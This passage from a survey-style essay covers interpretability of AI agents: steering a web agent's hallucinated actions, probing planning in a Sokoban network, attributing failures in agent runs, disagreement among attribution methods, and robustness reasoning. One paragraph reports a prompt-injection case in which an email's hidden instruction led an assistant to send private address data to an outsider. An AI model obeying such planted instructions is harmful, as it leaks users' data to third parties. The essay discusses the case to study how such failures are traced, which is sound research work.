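Here $w$ is the probe's weight vector, $\sigma$ is the spread of each activation in the training data, and the minus sign points the vector towards valid actions. The strength $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. Steering worked best at layer 17, at the start of the selector. The researchers then changed how the prompt lists the available actions, from the data format JSON to a numbered list, and applied the same vector again:

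| Strength $\alpha$ | Hallucinations fixed, JSON | Valid actions broken, JSON | Hallucinations fixed, numbered list | Valid actions broken, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

At strength 80, the vector fixed no hallucinated actions and broke 96.9% of valid ones. If the best rates held for all 2,071 actions, steering would cut the share of hallucinations from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and would have caused half of those remaining. This estimate is rough because the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 hallucinated actions, and the rates come from the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength.

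Steering shows that the direction has a causal effect, but not which components produce it or what in the input triggers it. The best place to intervene differed from the place where the error first became readable. At the end of the prompt, the same technique fixed at most 41.5% of hallucinations and broke 10.8% of valid actions.

When the prompt format changed but the tasks and selectors stayed the same, the share of hallucinations fixed fell by 27 percentage points and the probes became much less accurate. Probing and steering both assume that a direction found in one setting keeps its meaning in another. This direction apparently mixes information about hallucination with information about the layout of the prompt. Steering along it still fixed over half of the errors, so it doesn't encode only the format.

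Finally, the researchers applied an existing sparse autoencoder, which had learned 131,072 features from text rather than from agents' runs. This approach assumes that ordinary text contains the concepts the agent's choices depend on. They ranked the features by how much their responses differed between hallucinated and valid actions. Most of the top ten features promoted words with no evident connection to the errors. Aghzal and colleagues suspect that concepts such as keeping to a strategy arise mainly when a model acts in an environment. But they examined layer 27, while steering worked best at layers 17 and 18, so the choice of layer may also have contributed to the poor result.

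### A failure that lies partly outside the network

An agent's success depends on its environment as well as its model, so *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues) questions the closed-system assumption that everything needed to explain a failure is inside the model. For example, a model may go through much the same steps when it tries to type into a search box whether or not the page has one, but the attempt is a hallucination only when the box is missing. If so, there may be no separate "hallucination mechanism" to find, and the explanation would have to cover how the model forms the intention to search, how it checks that intention against the page, and what the page contains.

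The same work separates surface-level failures, such as a malformed command, from trajectory-level failures, in which the output is well formed but the agent has made the wrong decision. After a wrong decision, several steps may run normally before anything visibly fails. An investigator who patches only the last step would then be examining the wrong computation.

One reply is that existing tools will be enough once researchers design their experiments more carefully. Aghzal and colleagues accept that these tools already give partial insights, but expect component-by-component tests to become unmanageable when many components contribute to the same behaviour. Another reply is that developers can find failures by testing behaviour and reduce them with better training data, without examining the agent's internals. Such testing can miss rare failures, and training that removes a visible error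 may leave its internal cause in place. For this web agent, though, the software could simply reject any action that is not on the list, which would stop the hallucinated actions without explaining them.

### Reading a plan in a puzzle-playing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines a network that plays on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. "Model-free" means its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of its moves. It nevertheless behaves as if it plans ahead, and it solves more levels when it is made to stand still for a few steps before its first move. This behaviour alone does not prove it plans, because a network that follows rules of thumb might also do better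 with extra computation.

The researchers therefore began by defining an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They looked for evidence of each condition using the same two concepts, which apply to every square of the board. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

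The network was easy to probe for these concepts because each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, as an 8 by 8 grid with 32 numbers for every square. The network runs through the layers three times per move, and each pass is called a tick. A probe that read only the 32 numbers at one square, and so needed just 160 weights, predicted both concepts far better than control probes that read the board instead of the activations. The information was therefore in the network and not computed by the probe. Letting the probe also read the neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

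Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a plan, with connected arrows leading from boxes to targets. The researchers tracked these arrows from tick to tick. In their examples, paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced a blocked route with a detour. They also kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks in each. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those ticks, as expected if the agent was refining a plan. The evidence that the agent evaluates alternatives was weaker because it consisted mainly of selected examples.

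Finally, the researchers changed the plan to see whether the agent would follow. They built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 in which the choice concerned the agent's own path and 200 in which it concerned a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes:

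| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, untrained probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples the researchers examined, the probes also showed a different plan after an intervention, so the agent seems to have changed its plan and not just its next move. The controls varied widely between untrained probes, so the smallest gap in the table, for boxes at layer 1, is less convincing than the others.

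The researchers also linked the internal plan to the behaviour that had first suggested planning, the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra thinking time. They saved a copy of the network after every million steps of experience, for the first 50 million. Extra thinking time helped more in the copies where probes could read the plan more accurately. This correlation would be weak evidence alone, because many abilities improve together during training. Combined with the interventions, it supports the view that the agent uses the extra time to improve the plan that the probes read.

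### What the network's circuits added

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did similar work at the same time on a separately trained network of the same design. They changed single steps of the network's plan on hard levels from a standard collection. The probe for box directions was accurate, scoring 86 out of 100, and changing its reading redirected the box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without jamming the box. The probe for the agent's own direction scored 72, but changing its reading had the intended effect in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

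This result and the 90% to 99% in the table above come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. In the specially built levels, the agent had two workable routes and the intervention covered the entire short one. On the hard levels, the intervention was meant to produce an arbitrary change at one square, while the activations at all the other squares still supported the original plan.

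The 2024 study also suggested why the agent sometimes walks in circles before making a push that it cannot undo. Its plan changes 60% faster during those circles than at other times, so it has apparently learned to circle to give itself time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any value that the network assigned to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search by generating several plans and picking the best.

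Neither set of probes could show how the network constructs a plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the 2024 network directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. They found that many channels each represent a single direction. If the "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box to the right from there. An investigator can therefore read the plan from the channels without a probe.

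They counted 59 such path channels. To test the classification, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6% for the path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To account for the difference in group size, they also tested a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%.

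The channels also helped explain the weak results of the 2024 probes, which had put some of their weight on channels that only happened to correlate with the plan. Changing the agent's direction through its own channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The remaining failures probably occurred because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

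Once the researchers knew where the plan was located, they could work out how the agent builds it. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and activate the path channels on the squares beside them. Others, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, copy that activation to the next square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing the last few steps and letting another route take over. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

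The researchers confirmed several of these steps by intervening on the network. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the plan-extension kernels by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards (including the walls).

This mechanism also changes the answer about search. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that the path activations work rather like values, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the strongest path wins. Path length is not part of these values, but short paths tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner. An investigator looking for one number that rates a whole plan could easily have missed these values.

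The account still has gaps. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and the 10.5% drop shows that the channels outside the plan have some effect. Most of the detail comes from a single network, though its main mechanisms also appeared in four others the researchers trained from different random starting points.

### Why the Sokoban findings fit together better

In Sokoban, every method was applied to the network's predictions of the direction in which the agent or a box would enter or leave a particular square. The probes read these predictions, the extra ticks showed them improving, the interventions changed them, and the circuit study found where the network stores them and how the weights extend them. A weakness in one finding therefore raised a specific question that the next method could be used to investigate. For example, when interventions using the agent probe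 had little effect, it made sense to ask which channels the probe was reading.

The web-agent techniques had no such common object. The logit lens gave words, the component tests gave layers, patching gave a part of the prompt, and the probe gave a direction in the activations. These may all belong to one process, but the results don't connect them. Nobody knows whether the heads in layer 22 read the probe's direction, or which entries in the list of actions affect that direction. The study would have needed a hypothesis that all the techniques could test, such as that the model represents the fact that the page has a search box.

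The agents also differ in ways that favour Sokoban. The 2024 network has 1.29 million weights, over 5,000 times fewer than Qwen2.5-7B. Its memory has the same shape as the board, so localizability holds in a convenient form. The game's rules are fixed and deterministic, and researchers can build two levels that differ only in the length of a route. On live websites, researchers could not produce reliable pairs even for a single step. The closed-system assumption also causes less trouble in Sokoban, because anyone who knows the rules can work out what a planned push will do.

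The questions also differed in difficulty. The Sokoban studies mainly explained how an agent does what it was trained to do, and the researchers had a good definition of planning to guide their search. Aghzal and colleagues wanted to know why an agent fails, and failures may have many causes. The three Sokoban studies were also by overlapping groups of researchers, who had more opportunity to correct earlier results than a single case study allows. The comparison therefore does not show that adding methods works for small networks and fails for large ones, but it does suggest that the choice of a common object matters more than the number of methods, and that finding one is much harder when an agent reads and writes free text.

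### Finding the decisive step first

With a language-model agent, an investigator must also decide which step to analyse. A run may contain dozens of steps, and the one that looks wrong may result from something much earlier. Searching the written record can narrow the choice before anyone examines activations.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do this by replaying a run piece by piece. They divide the record into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory or the result of a tool. After adding each component, they measure how likely the model is to produce the action $a$ that it eventually took. The gain from component $i$ is

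$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

A large gain means that a component made the action much more likely. Each sentence in that component gets one score for how much the action's probability falls without it and another for how well it supports the action on its own.

In one case, a personal assistant had to read an email about a project. The email contained a hidden instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the agent obeyed. The replay identified the step in which the email arrived, and the sentence scores identified the malicious instruction. In another case, an assistant that was supposed to encourage extreme frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user described how an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

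Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they constructed with Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In 94% of tests, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The gain also depends on the order of the components, so if two contain the same information, the first may receive all the credit. This would be a problem for the web agent, which often finds the same selector value in both its history and the current list.

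Even so, the result would give a study of the model's internals a much better starting point. An investigator could remove the malicious sentence from the email, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and patch activations between the two versions at that one step. This avoids comparing runs that have already diverged, but it would not reveal a cause that lies in the model's training rather than in the record of the run.

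For failed runs, the usual goal is to find the earliest mistake that led to the wrong final result. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve language models the transcripts of failed runs and asked them to name the step where that mistake occurred. The highest accuracy by any model was 52% on short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and 39% on long runs, which averaged 29.

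Probes on small models identified the mistaken step more often than the same models' written answers did. With Qwen2.5-7B, the model from the web-agent study, a probe identified it in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompting method. On long runs the figures were 29% and 7%. The probes learned from transcripts in which people had marked the mistake, so their advantage partly reflects that training. At these rates, an investigator would often start from the wrong step, so they should examine several candidates before patching anything.

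## Why do methods give different answers about the same system?

The techniques that Aghzal and colleagues used on their web agent described different things, so their results could hardly contradict one another. Feature attribution scores are easier to compare, and two attribution methods often rank different features first, even for the same output of the same model. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods define "contribution" differently, and some of it comes from the model and its data.

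### Six methods on the same predictions

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. To most of them, disagreement meant that two explanations listed different top features, ranked them differently, or gave one feature opposite signs. Only one thought the scores themselves were comparable between methods.

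The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if the explanations also give it the same rank, the same sign, or both, respectively. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One of them, rank correlation, is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

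Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the results, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores in a similar way. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient; Gradient × Input; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. The data covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

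For a neural network that predicted the defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

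On the data about defendants and loan applicants, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. A likely reason is that only the second pair multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Suppose a model outputs $3x_1 + x_2$, and the input is $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the plain gradient ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient × Input gives 0.3 and 2, so it ranks $x_2$ first. Both rankings are correct, because a small change in $x_1$ would affect the output more than the same change in $x_2$, but $x_2$ contributes more to the current output.

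In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners each looked at five pairs of explanations for the defendants' scores and judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When they saw a disagreement, they relied on KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was available, and on Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third were intuitions about the features, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two would measure faithfulness. These 14 people are the basis for the paper's headline figure that 86% of practitioners either use arbitrary rules or do not know what to do.

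Choosing the explanation that best fits intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. But measuring faithfulness would not always have identified a single best explanation, because two conflicting explanations can both be correct.

### Two correct answers about a copied feature

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply them to a model, imagine revealing the features of an input one at a time, in random order. A feature's score is the average change in the expected output when its turn comes. With two features there are only two orders, so

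$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ have been revealed. The score $\phi_2$ has the same form with 1 and 2 exchanged.

This formula does not specify how to fill in the hidden features. The marginal version draws their values from the data without regard to the revealed features, while the conditional version draws only values that are compatible with the revealed features.

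Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both have a mean of 0. For the input in question, both equal 1.

| Revealed features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. When $x_2 = 1$ is all we know, the marginal version still draws $x_1$ from all the data, and its average is 0. The conditional version takes into account that $x_1$ must also be 1. The marginal scores are therefore

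$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The marginal scores $(1, 0)$ correctly show which inputs the model uses, since changing $x_2$ alone would never change the output. The conditional scores $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ correctly measure how much information each feature gives about the output. Either feature alone is enough to predict the output exactly, so they share the credit equally.

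The copy does not have to be exact. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a similar example in which both features are 0 or 1 and $x_2$ matches $x_1$ only with some probability. If they match 90% of the time and both are 1, the marginal scores are $(0.5, 0)$ and the conditional ones $(0.3, 0.2)$. The paper calls the conditional result misleading, since the model never uses $x_2$. Others want the unused feature to get credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which lenders reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods and thereby exclude certain racial groups. A model given only the neighbourhood has no input for race, but an auditor would still want to know that race predicts its decisions.

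*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes one case where marginal scores worked better and one where conditional scores did. Applicants who wanted to know why a model had made its prediction could change that prediction more effectively by following marginal scores. For biologists looking for the genes behind an effect, conditional scores identified more of the correct genes when the model had kept only a few of many correlated ones.

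Each version also has a practical drawback. Computing conditional scores requires estimating how all the features depend on one another. Marginal scores require running the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as $x_1 = -1$ with $x_2 = 1$. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how this makes the model extrapolate into regions where it had little or no training data. Yet only these combinations distinguish a model that outputs $x_1$ from one that outputs $x_2$ or the average of the two. All three models behave identically on the real data and get the same conditional scores.

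The coin and the end wall in the original CoinRun levels are related in the same way as $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the agent's policy responded only to the wall, a conditional method would still assign importance to the coin. A marginal method would avoid this, but it would require running the network on inputs with a wall but no coin. Probes and gradients inside a network differ in a similar way, which is one reason the two rankings by Tiwari and colleagues shared so few features.

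### Other sources of disagreement

Correlated features are only one cause of disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many conflicts in the literature to choices that users rarely see, such as which number the method explains. In CoinRun, for example, attribution maps for the critic and the policy explain different numbers. The choice of features also matters, because scores for pixels, regions and words are not directly comparable.

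Two further choices are the baseline and the treatment of interactions, which occur when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose an agent's score for jumping is $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the agent is on the ground and $x_2$ is 1 if there is an obstacle ahead. Both are 1, so the agent jumps. Three common rules give these scores for $(x_1, x_2)$:

| Rule | Baseline: in the air, no obstacle | Baseline: on the ground, no obstacle |
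|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to the baseline and record the change | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Average over both orders, as Shapley values do | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Reset the feature to its baseline value and record the drop | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Sarpong and Commey use the same product to show how the baseline changes the result of Integrated Gradients, which here matches the Shapley row. When the baseline is the agent in the air, neither feature has any effect alone and both are necessary, so the three rules give three different answers. All the rules agree when the baseline is the agent on the ground, because only the obstacle differs from it.

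With images, the baseline is whatever replaces the hidden part of the picture. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They used the same method throughout, replacing one patch of the image and recording how the network's output changed. They varied the size and shape of the patches and what replaced them, such as the image's minimum value, shuffled pixels or a substitute patch. The resulting maps were ambiguous and even contradictory. Brightness has a physical meaning in radar images, so the network may respond to a uniform patch meant to be blank as if it were a real surface.

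Finally, answers can differ because of estimation error. Computing exact Shapley values for $d$ features requires the model's output for $2^d$ combinations of them, which is generally infeasible for more than about 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore samples combinations at random, so two runs on the same input can rank the features differently.

### Finding regions where methods agree

In the jumping example, the rules agreed once the comparison stayed on the ground. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, search for such restrictions automatically. Their algorithm takes two attribution methods and divides the data into regions $\Omega_1, \Omega_2, \dots$ so as to minimise the remaining difference between their scores, for example

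$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega_k} \sum_i \left(\phi_i^{(1)}(x) - \phi_i^{(2)}(x)\right)^2$$

The algorithm recalculates both sets of scores for each region using only that region's data. It builds the regions as a small decision tree, with splits such as "working day or not", to keep them easy to describe.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods fill in hidden features the same way, any difference between their scores comes from interactions. When the methods treat interactions the same way but one is marginal and the other conditional, the difference comes from dependence between features. The algorithm therefore searches for splits that remove one of these causes.

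They tested it on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, such as the time, temperature and humidity. In one comparison, the average effect of the hour over the whole dataset differed greatly from its effect in individual cases, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Splitting the data by type of day removed much of the difference.

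The table shows the remaining disagreement as a percentage of the disagreement over the whole dataset. The ranges cover a neural network and two kinds of tree-based model. Three levels of splits produce at most eight regions.

| Source of disagreement | What the methods explain | Left after one level | Left after three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Single predictions | 26–30% | 3–4% |
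| Interactions | Overall importance | 36–42% | 3–6% |
| Correlated features | Single predictions | 36–37% | 11–16% |
| Correlated features | Overall importance | 21–26% | 2–5% |

The researchers chose the regions using training data and measured the disagreement on separate test data, so the reductions are not just overfitting. But because the algorithm selects regions for agreement between methods, that agreement is not independent evidence that the scores are faithful. An investigator can still use it to identify where a simple statement, such as "rentals rise in the afternoon", holds whichever method they use.

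Herbinger and colleagues note that effects that vary smoothly may need many regions, and that they reduced interactions and correlations separately. All their data was tabular. The approach would fail if $x_2$ were an exact copy of $x_1$, because the two would still be equal in every region. The marginal and conditional scores would then converge only as the regions became so narrow that neither feature varied. Dividing the original CoinRun levels into regions would likewise never separate the coin from the wall.

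### A check for real disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps before anyone reports that two methods disagree about a model:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare how they treat absent features, and compare their baselines.
3. Measure each method's estimation error by running it again with a much larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps do not account for the difference.

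Many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured fail the second step. The plain gradient has no baseline and describes the effect of small changes to the input, whereas KernelSHAP compares the input with typical data, so there was no reason to expect them to rank features the same way.

However, the check does not cover how methods divide the credit for an interaction. The three rules in the jumping example differ only in this respect. They explain the same output with the same features and baseline, and their scores are exact. With the agent in the air as the baseline, they would pass the first three steps and count as a real disagreement. An investigator should therefore also compare how the methods treat interactions.

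When two methods differ in one known respect, an investigator who knows their definitions can learn more from both sets of scores than from either alone. A gap between marginal and conditional scores shows that the features depend on one another in a way that affects the output, and a gap between two rules with the same baseline reveals an interaction. Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that disagreement between methods that make different choices reflects those choices and not the model is therefore too strong.

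### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Explanations can also disagree when the method stays the same but the model changes. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets. Four were built from decision trees and the fifth was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Their average accuracies ranged from 79.2% to 82.7%. The study compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, using only the test cases on which all five models made the same prediction (about 68%).

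In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree-based model and logistic regression. One tree-based model and logistic regression both rated some defendants as high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in logistic regression.

Different explanations of two models that make the same decisions can both be right, because the models are different functions. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a decision tree can learn the interaction, while logistic regression has to approximate it by adding separate contributions. The two models can still agree on every yes-or-no decision, because each decision depends only on whether the model's output is above a threshold.

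The size of the gap between model types is less certain. Thackshanaramana used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for logistic regression, and Sarpong and Commey point out that SHAP algorithms can treat absent features differently. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to all the models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Using the same method for every model could explain the smaller gap, but so could the fact that LIME approximates every model with a linear one. In a control experiment, the correlation between tree-based models that differed only in their random seed was perfect, but the software is deterministic at its default settings, so these models were probably identical.

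The results on neural networks matter most for agents. In a further comparison, explanations of pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, hardly more than the 0.509 between neural networks and either of the other model types. Retraining the same kind of network can apparently change the explanation about as much as switching to another kind of model. An explanation of an agent from one training run may therefore not apply to an agent from the next, even if both behave alike in tests. Surrogate models of different types can also imitate the same agent equally well but lead to different explanations of its actions.

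### Is disagreement useful or fatal?

Some researchers use disagreement between methods as a source of insight. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows the rules inside a tree-based model next to scores from LIME and two versions of SHAP. Users look for conflicts and judge them against their knowledge of the subject. In a very small trial, three specialists found the interface useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble relating rules to scores. Some of the conflicts arise simply because the interface counts how many rules mention a range of values, and a range can appear in many rules that affect few predictions.

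Subject knowledge is also a risky way to settle a conflict between methods, because it shows what a sensible model would do, which may differ from what the actual model does. Someone who knew the rules of CoinRun would have favoured the explanation that the agent pursues the coin.

The opposing view is that disagreement makes explanations useless where people most need them. A defendant or a regulator wants one reason, and whoever chooses the method also influences the answer. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much the attribution maps of three networks that diagnose chest X-rays changed during the last phase of training. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly before and after that phase. With the LayerCAM method, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.777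 compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. Grad-CAM++ reversed the order, giving InceptionV3 0.643 and DenseNet201 0.690. A developer could truthfully report whichever result was more flattering. Elangovan and Ting want any general claim of stability to rest on several methods, and any other claim to name the method used.

The objection is strongest when nobody has said what the explanation is for. A defendant who asks what would have changed the decision needs a marginal score or, better, a direct test of that change. An auditor looking for a stand-in for race needs a conditional score. Once the question is fixed, most of the conflicting scores measure something else, and averaging them would produce a number that doesn't help with any question. The remaining disagreement is between different models, and in those cases the reason for a decision is a fact about the model rather than the case.

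Investigators of agents can often build situations in which the correlated features vary independently, which is not possible with loan records. Marginal and conditional scores coincide when features vary independently, so the two versions would no longer divide credit differently between the coin and the wall in levels where the coin is placed at random. Investigators can also directly observe how the agent really behaves in those levels.

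## When does agreement between methods count as evidence?

Several methods can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose an attribution map, a surrogate model and a record of past behaviour all indicated that the original CoinRun agent pursues the coin. All three would be largely wrong. The value of agreement as evidence depends on how each method could have gone wrong, and philosophers of science have debated this subject since the 1960s.

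### The argument from robustness

Biologists who model animal populations cannot include everything that matters, so all their models contain false assumptions. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, asked how to tell whether a result reflects biology or comes from a simplification. He summed up his answer as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He proposed building several models that share the biological assumption of interest but simplify in different ways, and he called a result robust if it appears in all of them.

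One of his examples is the claim that unpredictable environments favour species that can live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from three models: one with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of conditions, and one that tracks two variants of a gene. The first two do not include genetics. The claim is therefore unlikely to depend on the number of habitats or on leaving out genetics.

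Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, applied the idea to any use of several "means of determination" to establish that something is real. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives the example of several bathroom scales from different manufacturers that all show 300 pounds. The person standing on them very probably weighs 300 pounds. Any one scale may be faulty, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if different faults produced the same wrong number. The argument assumes that the scales have no fault in common.

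### Can false models support a true conclusion?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains their argument. If investigators know that at least one of the models is true, then anything all the models imply must be true. If they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, the shared result may be false. But Levins proposed the method for simplified models, which are all, strictly speaking, false.

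Levins himself described a case of misleading agreement. Two quite different models imply that populations with a higher growth rate $r$ are smaller on average. One is the standard equation for a population $x$ in an environment that can support $K$ animals:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K}$$

The other model describes many predators and their prey and has no limit $K$. The two models agreed because in both, a high $r$ also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended when defining $r$. Subtracting a term $px$ for animals lost to outside predators can reverse the result. The population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which increases with $r$.

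In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that the critics had left out what the models share. Let $C$ be the core assumption common to every model, and let $V_1, V_2, \dots$ be the assumptions that vary. If $C$ combined with each $V_i$ implies the result $R$, and the $V_i$ cover every plausible alternative, then $C$ alone is enough for $R$. Agreement therefore shows which assumption the result depends on, but we still need observations to establish whether that assumption is true.

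Weisberg develops this reply with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the average ratio of predators to prey is $rb/m$, where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, and $b$ is the rate at which predators turn food into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. Putting a limit $K$ on the prey changes the ratio to

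$$r\left(\frac{b}{m} - \frac{1}{aK}\right)$$

where $a$ is the rate at which predators catch prey. The pesticide still lowers it. The endless regular cycles of the simplest model, by contrast, disappear as soon as the limit is added. Weisberg concludes that robustness supports a conditional claim: if two species affect each other in this way, a general pesticide will favour the prey. Anyone who wants to apply the claim to real fish must first find out whether the condition holds for them.

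The same reasoning applies to interpretability methods. If a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder both found a "coin" direction in the CoinRun agent, the finding would not depend on the labels the probe needs or the sparsity the autoencoder needs. But their agreement would not support their shared assumption that concepts correspond to directions.

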